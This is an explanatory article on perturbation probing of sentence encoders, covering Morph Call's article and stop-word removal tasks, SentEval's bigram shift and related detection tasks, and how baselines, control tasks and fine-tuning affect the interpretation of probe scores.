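# Perturbation probing tasks: testing sentence encoders with article removal, stop-word removal and subject-number changes

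## What a perturbation probe asks, and how it differs from an ordinary diagnostic probe

A perturbation probing task tests a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The experimenter changes some sentences in one controlled way, for example by deleting their articles or giving the subject the wrong grammatical number, and then trains a simple classifier to tell changed sentences from unchanged ones. The classifier's only input is the encoder's list of numbers, so if it succeeds on new sentences, that list must contain information about the change. In *Morph Call*, Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova (2021) presented such tasks as a new type and built eight of them from English, French, German and Russian text, although tests with swapped or replaced words were already in use by 2018.

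The method is a branch of probing, which researchers took up in the mid-2010s because they could not tell what sentence encoders were capturing, even when the encoders did well on practical tasks. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) point to a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where checking for negation words is enough to get good accuracy. They preferred simple questions, such as the tense of the main verb, because these make hidden shortcuts easier to control. A probe is a classifier that answers such a question from an encoder's output. An ordinary diagnostic probe predicts a property of an intact sentence, whereas a perturbation probe predicts whether someone has altered the sentence in one specified way.

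### From a sentence to a vector

The list of numbers is the sentence vector. It usually has hundreds or thousands of entries, always the same number however long the sentence is. Most current encoders are transformers, networks that first produce a vector for each word or word piece that depends on the surrounding words. Older static word vectors, such as those of the fastText library, don't depend on the surrounding words, so "has" gets the same vector in every sentence.

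Mean pooling, the usual way to combine many vectors into one, averages them entry by entry. Three words with the vectors (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4) give the sentence vector (2, 2). *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which introduced a well-known encoder, tried the mean, the largest value in each position, and the output at a special opening token, and made the mean its default. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) still describes the mean as the most widely used option. People now also take sentence vectors from text-generating models, where the last token's vector or a weighted mean is common, as the methods compared in *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) show.

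Averaging matters for perturbation probes because most of the changes are small. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that mean pooling dilutes signals carried by only a few tokens. In a twenty-word sentence, a shift in one word's vector moves the sentence vector by a twentieth as much. A transformer may partly offset this, since a wrong word can also alter the vectors of its neighbours.

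### The probe and its score

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. With two classes, this is logistic regression, the classifier in Morph Call. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The encoder stays frozen, so training adjusts only the weights and the constant.

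Probes use such a weak classifier because a stronger one might learn the task itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes experiments by Hewitt and Liang with randomised labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them. Non-linear probes did nearly as well on those labels as on the real ones, while linear probes showed a larger gap. However, a linear probe may miss information that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

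The score in Morph Call is the AUC, or "area under the curve". Google's teaching page *Classification* explains it as the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For a perturbation probe, the positive examples are the changed sentences. Suppose the probe gives two changed sentences the values 0.9 and 0.4, and two intact sentences 0.6 and 0.2. The changed sentence has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Calculating the AUC doesn't require choosing a cut-off above which a sentence counts as changed.

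### The recipe

An experiment of this kind runs as follows.

1. Collect natural sentences. Morph Call drew its sentences from treebanks, which are collections with a grammatical analysis of every word.
2. Write a rule that makes exactly one kind of change, for example "find the subject of the main clause and swap its singular form for the plural, or the reverse", and apply it.
3. Label the original sentences "intact" and the new versions "changed", and keep the two classes equal in size.
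4. Divide the sentences into training, validation and test parts. An original and its changed version should stay in the same part. Otherwise the probe meets a test sentence whose near-twin it has learned under the opposite label.
5. Run every sentence through the frozen encoder and pool the word vectors into one.
6. Train the probe on the training vectors, choose its settings on the validation vectors, and compute the AUC on the test vectors.

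Experimenters often repeat the last two steps for each layer of the encoder. They also need a lexical baseline, which is the same classifier trained on word or character counts or on averaged static vectors. Without one, a score of 0.9 is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how well the classifier would have done using the words alone.

Apart from the change to the sentence, an ordinary diagnostic probe could use the same recipe. The two kinds of probe are used to answer different questions, and two tasks with confusingly similar names show how much those questions differ.

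### SubjNum and Subject Number

SubjNum is one of the ten tasks that Conneau and colleagues published in SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors. The probe must predict whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural. Subject Number is a Morph Call task in which the probe must predict whether a rule has changed the subject's number and so spoiled its agreement with the verb. Morph Call's example is "The girls has either pink or brown". The table sets that sentence beside its three relatives. (SubjNum itself contains only intact sentences. Its answers for the two faulty ones are there for comparison.)

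| Sentence | SubjNum answer | Subject Number answer |
|---|---|---|
| The girl has either pink or brown. | singular | intact |
| The girls have either pink or brown. | plural | intact |
| The girls has either pink or brown. | plural | changed |
| The girl have either pink or brown. | singular | changed |

The SubjNum answer follows from one word, "girl" or "girls", but no single word gives the Subject Number answer, because "girl", "girls", "has" and "have" each occur in both intact and changed sentences. "The girls has" is wrong because its subject and verb don't agree.

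Suppose a sentence vector is a plain average of static word vectors. A linear probe's raw score for the sentence is then an average of separate scores for its words, plus a constant. Changing "girl" to "girls" adds a fixed amount A to the score, and changing "has" to "have" adds a fixed amount B. If "The girl has" scores 0, then "The girls have" scores A + B, and the changed sentences "The girls has" and "The girl have" score A and B. If A is positive, "The girls has" scores higher than "The girl has", but "The girls have" also scores higher than "The girl have", so these two comparisons cancel. The other two cancel in the same way, so the AUC on these four sentences is exactly 0.5 for any weights. A linear probe can do better only if the encoder combines information about the subject and verb before averaging.

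Averaged word vectors face no such barrier on SubjNum. Conneau and colleagues used different subject nouns in the training and test sets, so that the classifier could not simply memorise nouns. Averaged static vectors still reached 82.1% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Static vectors encode whether a noun is plural, and the nouns in a sentence tend to match. In 75.9% of the test sentences, the subject's number was also the majority number of the whole sentence. A recurrent network with random, untrained weights reached 85.8% using the same static vectors. Most of the score was therefore available without help in finding the subject, although the probe does need that help when the nouns in a sentence disagree in number. Encoders trained on translation did better, at around 90%.

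### What the design gains and what it risks

In a perturbation task, the label records what the experimenter's script did, so nobody has to annotate the sentences and no annotator or parser can get the label wrong. Ordinary labels are often less reliable. SubjNum took its labels from an automatic parser, which was right on 88% of the 200 test sentences that one of the researchers checked. An encoder trained to imitate that parser scored 95.1%, above the supposed ceiling of 88%, because it had learned the parser's mistakes too.

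The label records only whether the rule changed the sentence. If the rule turns "The girl slept" into "The girls slept", the label is "changed", but the new sentence is grammatical because most English past-tense verbs do not show number. The rule has to pick sentences that the change makes ungrammatical, so it still needs a correct grammatical analysis.

A more important advantage of a perturbation probe is that the difference between its classes is known, because a changed sentence and its original are identical except for the edit. An ordinary probe for subject number may pick up other differences between sentences with singular and plural subjects, such as their topics or the other nouns they contain.

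Mikhailov and colleagues also argue, correctly, that automatic generation makes the tasks easy to carry over to other languages, though ordinary probes have much the same advantage. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models*, Ács, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) derived 247 ordinary tasks in 42 languages from treebank labels. Deleting stop-words, which are very frequent words on a fixed list, requires little more than the list. Changing a noun's number requires a tool or table that supplies the other form, which an ordinary probe doesn't need.

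The main risk is that the single edit separating the members of each pair also creates a crude statistical difference between the two classes that has nothing to do with grammar. A sentence that has lost its articles is shorter and contains no "the", so a probe can do well by detecting the absence of "the", without any information about where articles belong. Inflectional changes can create such differences too, though less obvious ones. If 70% of the subjects in the source text are singular and the rule reverses them all, 70% of the changed sentences have plural subjects. A probe that labels a sentence "changed" whenever its subject is plural is then right 70% of the time without using any information about the verb.

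### Trace, representation, reliance

People who report a high probing score tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that the change leaves a trace in the vector. A high AUC on unseen sentences is almost enough to establish this, because the vector is the probe's only source of information.

A stronger claim is that the encoder represents the grammatical property itself, such as whether subject and verb agree. The probe's score alone cannot support this claim, because any surface cue that correlates with the property will produce the same score. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this with models whose internal vectors did not contain a certain concept. When the concept was unrelated to the models' task, a probe for it stayed at about 50% accuracy, as it should. When the experimenters strengthened the correlation between the concept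 and the task in the data, the probe's accuracy rose because it was picking up information about the task, though the concept was still absent from the vectors. A perturbation probe can similarly rely on the number of articles, or only on whether the subject is singular or plural. This explanation is less likely if a lexical baseline scores near 0.5 or if the probe still works on a different kind of error.

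To say that an encoder relies on the information is a further claim, because it means that the encoder's output, or its performance on some task, depends on that information. Belinkov calls the lack of a connection between the probe and the model a main limitation of the approach. The probe is trained separately, after the encoder is finished, so its success shows only a correlation between the vector and the property. Testing whether the model uses the property requires an intervention, such as removing the information and seeing whether the model's output or performance changes.

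A recent example from outside grammar illustrates how wide the gap can be. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. They split that activity into components. Of the 100 components most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% of the answers, while removing components on both lists flipped 13 to 27%.

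### Four things to do with a changed sentence

Researchers train probes to detect the change in an altered sentence, and they also measure how far the sentence's vector moves from the original's. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022) starts from this measurement, using alterations meant to preserve the syntax, so a large movement counts against the encoder.

Comparing sentence vectors by similarity and training a probe on them can give opposite impressions of the same encoder, because a probe can pick out a small, consistent difference that barely affects overall similarity. In *SenTest* (2023), a small neural network told shuffled sentences from unshuffled ones with 90% accuracy, using only their Sentence-BERT vectors. Yet the vectors of shuffled and original sentences remained very similar by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point the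 same way. For example, if every intact sentence had the vector (10, 0) and every changed one (10, 1), their cosine similarity would be 0.995, but a probe could still separate them perfectly using the second entry.

Experimenters can also test a language model using string probability, the probability that the model assigns to a whole sentence. They take many pairs such as "The girl has either pink or brown" and "The girls has either pink or brown", and count how often the model assigns the intact sentence a higher probability. This requires no probe or labelled training examples, but it works only with models that assign probabilities to text, and many sentence encoders do not.

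The remaining use is to give the changed sentence to a system that performs a task and measure how much its performance drops. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020) did this with systems that judge the logical relation between two sentences. The experimenters took pairs that a system had classified correctly, then inserted, deleted or replaced a single function word, a word with a mainly grammatical role. All the systems did substantially worse on at least some of these edits than on ordinary held-out pairs. The edit often changes the correct answer, so a system has to work out what the new sentence means, not just notice that it changed. A fall in accuracy after a deletion is harder to interpret when the task required the deleted word's meaning, because part of the loss then comes from missing information, which would hurt a human reader too.

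## The first detection tasks: swapped words, replaced words and inverted clauses

Three of the ten SentEval tasks already had the perturbation format in 2018: bigram shift, semantic odd man out and coordination inversion. In each, the probe classifies sentences as original or modified. Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and half of them are modified.

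### What each task changes

Bigram shift swaps two random neighbouring words, so that "What are you doing out there?" becomes "What you are doing out there?" The sentence keeps the same length and the same words, so a method that only counts or averages words cannot detect the swap. The swap also creates new word pairs (bigrams), and the design does not control how unusual these are. Here the new pairs "what you", "you are" and "are doing" are all ordinary English. In another sentence from the dataset, "This is my Eve Christmas", the pair "Eve Christmas" is unusual enough to reveal the swap.

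The semantic odd man out task replaces one noun or verb with another. In one example, "real or a ploy" becomes "real or a spoonful". Here Conneau and colleagues did control for the frequency of word pairs. The pairs that the new word forms with its neighbours are about as frequent in the corpus as the original ones. They also used different replacement words in the training and test sets, so that a probe could not simply memorise them.

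Coordination inversion swaps two clauses joined by a conjunction. One changed sentence is "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories", whose original has the clause about memories first. Both versions are grammatical, and only the order of ideas is odd. The dataset is balanced for clause length so that a probe can't rely on, for example, a tendency for the longer clause to come second.

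In the last two tasks, no sentence appears in both its original and its modified form. This avoids pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite labels, but in other perturbation tasks such pairs make the difference between the classes clear.

### What people can detect

Some of the changes produce good sentences. For example, replacing "cork" with "onion" gives "He pulled out the large round onion and saw the amber balm inside", which is hardly stranger than the original. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible target.

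Conneau and colleagues estimated a realistic upper bound on accuracy by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to judge 1,000 test sentences per task. They kept only the judgements of workers who scored at least 90% on ten or more control sentences, whose labels two of the researchers had agreed on. The majority vote was right for 98.0% of sentences in bigram shift, 85.0% in coordination inversion and 81.2% in semantic odd man out. The last two figures are rough because filtering left an average of only 2.9 and 2.5 judgements per sentence, compared with 12 for bigram shift.

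### Scores of the baselines and encoders

The encoders were recurrent and convolutional networks, which were standard before transformers replaced them. The table gives results for one of them, BiLSTM-max, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value in each position of its output vectors. Its inputs are static fastText vectors. The probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and guessing gives 50.

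| | Bigram shift | Semantic odd man out | Coordination inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.0 | 81.2 | 85.0 |
| Word counts | 49.5 | 38.0 | 50.5 |
| Word-pair counts | 63.8 | 39.9 | 55.7 |
| Averaged static vectors | 50.8 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| BiLSTM-max, untrained | 70.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| BiLSTM-max, trained to translate into French | 73.7 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| BiLSTM-max, trained to produce parse trees | 82.1 | 73.2 | 71.9 |
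| BiLSTM-max, trained to judge inferences | 65.1 | 62.1 | 66.8 |

On bigram shift, averaged vectors score at chance, as expected, and word pairs help a little. The untrained network does better than both. Its weights are random, but its output at each word still depends on the surrounding words and their order, so a swap changes the output. Training it to translate adds only about three points. Training on parse trees adds much more, and a convolutional network trained this way has the best score, 83.6%. Training on inference, where the network learns to judge whether one sentence follows from another, makes all three scores worse than no training.

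An untrained encoder is therefore a necessary baseline. If an encoder scores 73.7% and the same architecture with random weights scores 70.6%, training accounts for only 3.1 of the 23.7 points above the 50% chance level. Wieting and Kiela (2019) found similarly small gains in *No Training Required*, where a trained BiLSTM-max beat their best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points on ten practical tasks.

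They also showed that the baseline's vector should be as long as the encoder's. Averaged word vectors with 300 entries scored 81.5% at sorting questions by type, and expanding the word vectors to 4,096 entries with a random matrix raised this to 88.8%. A longer vector gives the classifier more weights to work with. Matching the lengths matters less on bigram shift, because averaging loses word order and expanding the vectors can't restore it.

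### The puzzle of semantic odd man out

On semantic odd man out, a classifier using word counts scores 38.0%, which is worse than guessing. Conneau and colleagues take the similarly low score of word-pair counts as confirmation that superficial cues do not reveal the intruder. But on 10,000 balanced sentences, 38.0% is too far below 50% to be chance, and reversing every answer would give 62%. The likely cause is the rule that the training and test sets share no replacement words. If "spoonful" is an intruder in the training set, the classifier learns to associate it with modified sentences, but in the test set it occurs only where it was in the original text.

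The encoders' scores are also odd. Seven of the eight versions of BiLSTM-max, including the untrained one, scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, while versions that kept only the network's final state scored between 49.6% and 55.6%. Conneau and colleagues point out that information about word position should not help, because the replacement word can be anywhere in the sentence, and they suspect some other bias in the architecture.

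They also compared the untrained network's errors with people's. Only 48% of the sentences were intact, but people accepted 62%. The probe on the untrained network labelled 83% as modified, so it can have been right on at most 69%. It correctly flagged "I didn't come here to reunite you" (originally "undermine"), which people reasonably accepted, but it also flagged many originals for no apparent reason. The score probably reflects a surface cue rather than meaning, since training does not improve it and the errors make no sense to a reader.

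One possible explanation is padding, the filler symbols that programs add to short sentences so that all sentences in a batch have the same length. Wieting and Kiela note that the published results of InferSent, an earlier BiLSTM-max encoder, came from pooling over these symbols as well as the words. It isn't clear whether the 2018 probing experiments had the same flaw.

Three of the trained convolutional networks also scored above 73%, against 61.4% for the untrained one. Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, ran the same tasks on publicly available encoders, and the best score on semantic odd man out was only 59.2%, from the recurrent language model ELMo. ELMo also reached 85.2% on bigram shift, 15 points ahead of the next encoder family. Perone and colleagues credit its training as a language model, which makes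 unlikely word sequences easy to detect.

### Later uses

Researchers still use the three tasks, mostly to compare the layers of a model, as *MoLEx* (2025) does with RoBERTa, a transformer encoder. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), higher-order properties of sentences are easiest to decode from the middle layers of language models. *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings* (2021) uses the tasks to study transfer to other anomalies.

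*On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) rebuilt the bigram shift task for several languages. Models trained without position encodings, which give a transformer each word's position, did not beat chance (50%) in most languages. This is good evidence that the task depends on word order. Some models with position encodings also stayed at 50%, probably because their training had failed to converge, so a chance score can have more than one cause.

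The tasks don't suit every encoder or language. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) presents an encoder that needs a parse of each sentence, so it omits bigram shift and semantic odd man out, whose modified sentences can cause parsing errors. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) translates the coordination inversion task into French and Chinese. Translating inverted sentences is riskier than translating intact ones, because the translation may correct the odd order that the probe is supposed to detect.

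### How far the ranking depends on the probe

The choice of classifier and the number of training sentences may change which encoder scores highest, even though the vectors' contents stay the same. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested seven encoders, from averaged word vectors to the transformer BERT, on nine English tasks, including bigram shift. They used four kinds of classifier and six training-set sizes between 2,000 and 100,000, then calculated how well the encoder rankings correlated across these settings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

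With logistic regression, the rankings at two different sizes had an average correlation of 0.81 and a minimum of 0.52. For comparison, the correlation is 0.79 if the best of seven encoders drops to fourth place and the three below it each move up one. The rankings were about as stable with small neural networks. They were much less stable with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each entry of the vector as independent evidence, with an average correlation of 0.63 and a minimum of 0.17.

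The disagreement was sometimes greater between classifiers. Results from logistic regression and neural networks correlated at 0.78 on average, but those from logistic regression and naive Bayes at only 0.15, and in the worst case the correlation was slightly negative. These figures probably understate the agreement a little, because Eger and colleagues counted statistically insignificant correlations as zero, and with only seven encoders even a fairly high correlation can be insignificant.

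Eger and colleagues recommend logistic regression with about 10,000 training sentences, the setting whose rankings agreed best with those of most other settings. SentEval's default of 100,000 sentences and the much smaller size of 2,000 were among the least stable, so rankings from suites with small samples, such as Morph Call, may also be unstable. They add that their region of stability is not a "region of truth", since many settings can agree on a wrong ranking.

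They also tried making one class five or ten times as large as the other. For bigram shift and a task with wrongly conjugated verbs, the encoders' scores still correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with those from balanced data. For two ordinary diagnostic tasks, subject number and active or passive voice, the correlation was typically zero. They therefore kept their later datasets as balanced as possible, which is easy in a perturbation task because the experimenter decides how many sentences to change.

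Results for English did not reliably predict results for Turkish, Russian and Georgian. Bigram shift was the only task on which the encoders' scores correlated positively between all pairs of languages. But the task may not be equally meaningful in every language. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska (2019) left it out of their Polish tasks because word order may play a minor role in Polish.

### Control tasks: how much the probe learns by itself

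Even when a ranking is stable, the scores behind it can depend heavily on what the probe itself learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "run" is given "adverb", that is the right answer for every "run" in the training and test sets, and the probe has to memorise it. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

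On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer added just 0.1 points on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising the random ones. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut the score on random tags to 80.6% and barely changed the score on real tags, which was 97.2%.

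Control tasks can also reveal differences between trained and untrained networks that are not visible in their scores on the main task. ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% and an untrained network 96.3%, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

However, the gap depends on the vectors as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the experimenters replaced the trained model with a random one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike language, because it always gives a word such as "love" the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb.

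The check needs a different design for a detection task, because the arbitrary labels have to depend on something that recurs in the test set. Words recur there, but the label "changed" applies to a whole sentence, and the test sentences are new. If every sentence got its own random label, no probe could be expected to beat 50% on the test set, however much it had memorised, and selectivity would just be the real accuracy minus 50 percentage points.

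One option is to base the random labels on a single word, for example by giving all sentences with the same main verb the same label. This would show how much the probe can memorise from the words it can read in a sentence vector. If the labels were based on word pairs instead, many test pairs would be new to the probe, because there are far more pairs than words, although pairs might seem more natural for bigram shift. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) assigned random labels to word pairs in a task about the relation between two words.

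A second option is to shuffle the real labels within groups of similar sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state from one point in its written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat the shuffled-label controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

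For bigram shift, the groups could be sentences with and without a very rare word pair. Suppose the groups are equally large, and 70% of the sentences with a rare pair are changed, against 30% of the others. After shuffling within the groups, a probe can still reach 70% by detecting rare pairs. If the real probe scores 75%, that cue can account for all but five points. The method works only for cues that the experimenter has thought of. Grouping by a property that the edit doesn't change, such as sentence length in bigram shift, would again give a control score of about 50%.

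### What fine-tuning does to the scores

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a particular task and changes its weights. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) ran the three detection tasks on the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning. They used logistic regression as the probe and took the sentence vector either from the special opening token or by mean pooling.

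Fine-tuning on judgements of grammatical acceptability raised bigram-shift accuracy in the upper layers by 3.4 to 5.4 points with the opening token, but only by 0.7 to 1.7 points with mean pooling. Mean pooling on the original models already did about as well or better in nearly all cases. Mosbach and colleagues found that in RoBERTa the opening token drew on more of the sentence's words after fine-tuning, so at least part of the gain came from collecting existing information in that token rather than from learning syntax.

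Fine-tuning on film-review sentiment had the opposite effect. Bigram-shift accuracy in the upper layers fell by 4.6 to 7.2 points with the opening token and by 2.7 to 4.9 with mean pooling. Most changes on the other two tasks were smaller, though RoBERTa lost almost four points on each with mean pooling. The experiments could not show whether fine-tuning had removed the information or only made it inaccessible to a linear probe.

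## Detecting removed articles and stop-words

Unlike bigram shift, two of Morph Call's tasks delete words, so counting words is enough to detect the change. Classifiers that use only character or word-piece counts reach AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 on both, about the same as the transformer encoders. A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents any grammar.

### How Morph Call tests an encoder

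Mikhailov and colleagues took their sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks that applies one annotation scheme to many languages. They kept sentences of 5 to 25 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and balanced the classes. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. No sentence appears in more than one of these sets, but they do not say whether an original and its changed version are always in the same set.

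Of the eight perturbation tasks, Article Removal and Stop-words Removal delete words. The other six put a word into a wrong form: Subject Number, Subject Case, Predicate Number, Predicate Gender, Predicate Person and Deictic Word Number, which concerns words such as "this" and "these". Not every task exists in every language. Russian has no articles, for example, so Article Removal covers only English, French and German.

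The encoders are four multilingual transformers. M-BERT was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages and XLM-R on web text in 100. DistilBERT and MiniLM are distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger one. All four date from 2018 to 2020 and are no longer current, and none was designed to produce sentence vectors. Their scores can't be assumed to hold for newer encoders, but the shortcut in the removal tasks would still be available to those encoders because it comes from the data.

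For each layer, Mikhailov and colleagues averaged the token vectors and trained a logistic regression on the result. They report one AUC per encoder and task. For the suite's other task groups, this figure is an average over all layers, and it presumably is here too. An encoder's best layer may therefore score somewhat higher than the published figure.

### What the article rule deletes

One of Morph Call's examples changes "It's on loan, by the way" to "It's on loan, by way". Mikhailov and colleagues note that deleting an article can affect the meaning as well as the syntax, and here "by way" no longer means "incidentally".

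They do not state whether the rule deletes every article in a sentence or only some. This matters because if it deletes them all, any sentence that contains an article must be intact. The scores suggest that it deletes all or nearly all of them. Suppose the rule deleted only one article per sentence, and that half of the original sentences had one article and half had two. Half of the changed sentences would then still contain an article. A classifier that counted articles would rank 75% of the pairs of original and changed sentences correctly and tie on 25%, for an AUC of 0.875. The best count baseline in English reaches 0.99. It also uses short sequences of word pieces, which could reveal some of the gaps left by deleted articles, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

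The original sentences in this task also seem to be ones that contain an article. The three parts of the English dataset add up to about 9,700 sentences, against 15,784 for stop-word removal, as one would expect if sentences without articles were left out. (The published total for the article task is also 15,784, apparently a copying error.)

### What counts as a stop-word

For the other removal task, Mikhailov and colleagues used the stop-word lists of NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. These lists do not correspond to a grammatical category. In *Stop Removing Stopwords*, Dickinson (2026) traces them to search systems from the 1950s onward, whose designers dropped very common words partly to save space, shrinking the document file by 30 to 50%. Stop-word removal is therefore a much larger change than article removal, and might delete five to eight words from a sixteen-word sentence.

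How much stop-word removal changes a sentence depends on the list. Dickinson studied how removal affects the classification of US Supreme Court opinions, using English lists from three software libraries: NLTK (198 words), scikit-learn (318) and spaCy (326). A single list can also be inconsistent. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, cite a list that includes "hasn't" but not "hadn't", and warn that a list may not fit the program that splits the text into words. This could matter in Morph Call, because English treebanks split "don't" into "do" and "n't", so a script that looks up each token separately might delete "do" and leave "n't".

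The English stop-word list in the toolkit NLTK includes negations such as "not", although the programming tutorial *Stop words with NLTK* describes stop-words as words that "just contain no meaning". In 2013 Parkar, a programmer who needed "and", "or" and "not" as search operators, asked on Stack Overflow how to keep them when filtering with NLTK's list. The English list from Snowball, a project for reducing words to their stems, also contains "no", "nor" and "not".

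Removing stop-words can reverse a sentence's meaning. "The drug is not safe for children" and "The drug is safe for children" both become "drug safe children". Dickinson gives a legal example from the US Constitution, whose Privileges and Immunities Clause and separate Privileges or Immunities Clause both become "privileges immunities". Morph Call classes stop-word removal as a syntactic perturbation, but an encoder could also react to the lost meaning, and the probe's score does not distinguish between the two.

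### The scores beside the baselines

The count baselines in Morph Call use the same logistic regression as the encoder probes. Their input is the frequency of every sequence of one to four characters, or one to four word pieces, with less weight on sequences that occur in many sentences. Another baseline averages static fastText vectors, and the simplest uses only the sentence's length in characters. The table gives AUCs, with ranges across the four encoders and two ways of splitting words into pieces.

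| Task | Encoders | Character counts | Word-piece counts | Averaged static vectors | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, English | 0.97–0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Articles, German | 0.96–0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Articles, French | 0.95–0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Stop-words, English | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Stop-words, Russian | 0.94–0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

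Mikhailov and colleagues give no encoder scores for stop-word removal in German and French, where the count baselines reach 0.98 to 0.99.

In every row, the best count baseline is within 0.01 of the best encoder, a gap too small to rank them by. The English article task has only 972 test sentences, so an AUC near 0.98 has a sampling error of roughly 0.005. Averaging over layers also probably lowers the encoders' figures a little, so at their best layers they may well be slightly better than the counts. But 0.98 is so close to the maximum of 1 that a large advantage couldn't appear even if one existed.

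Length is a poor cue, even though every changed sentence is shorter than its original, because the AUC compares random pairs of changed and intact sentences. A 20-word sentence that has lost two articles is still longer than most intact ones. The classifiers must therefore be detecting that words are missing.

Mikhailov and colleagues similarly attribute the strong count baselines to the removal tasks involving "a limited set of words". They also observe that the encoders solve the removal tasks better than the inflection tasks. However, this does not show that encoders are more sensitive to missing function words than to wrong inflections, because the removal tasks are also much easier for a classifier with no encoder.

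The small differences between languages may arise because some articles have other uses. English "the" is almost always an article, but German "die" can also mean "who" or "which", and French "le" can mean "him" or "it". If the rule deletes only true articles, these other uses remain in the changed sentences, so the word's presence is a less reliable sign that a sentence is intact.

### Why a linear probe can detect missing articles

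If every original sentence has at least one article and the rule deletes all articles, checking whether a sentence contains an article separates the classes perfectly. A linear probe on a mean-pooled vector can do this check, at least approximately, even though the vector has no separate entry for each word.

As in the example with "girl" and "girls", the probe's raw score is an average of separate scores for the words, plus a constant. For n tokens with the vectors v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, weights w and a constant b, it is

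(w·v₁ + w·v₂ + … + w·vₙ)/n + b.

The dot in w·v₁ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If the weights give every article a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0, the average score is k/n, where k is the number of articles and n is the number of tokens in the sentence.

For a small example, let the vectors have two entries:

- "the" and "a": (1, 0)
- "dog": (0, 3)
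- "chased": (0, 1)
- "cat": (0, 2)

"The dog chased a cat" has the mean vector (0.4, 1.2), and "Dog chased cat" has (0, 2). A probe with the weights (1, 0) reads off the first entry, which is 0.4 for the intact sentence and 0 for the changed one. The result is the same for longer sentences. With one article among 25 tokens, the longest sentence that Morph Call allows, the score is 0.04, which is still above 0. Every intact sentence scores higher than every changed one, so the AUC is 1.0. (Reversing the sign of the weights gives changed sentences the higher score, as the AUC requires.)

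This probe has no information about where articles belong. "Dogs chase cats" is grammatical, but it scores 0, just like "Dog chased cat", so the probe would label it changed. "Dog the chased cat a" scores 0.4, so the probe would label it intact. The probe makes no such mistakes on the test set if every intact sentence in the set contains an article and no changed sentence does.

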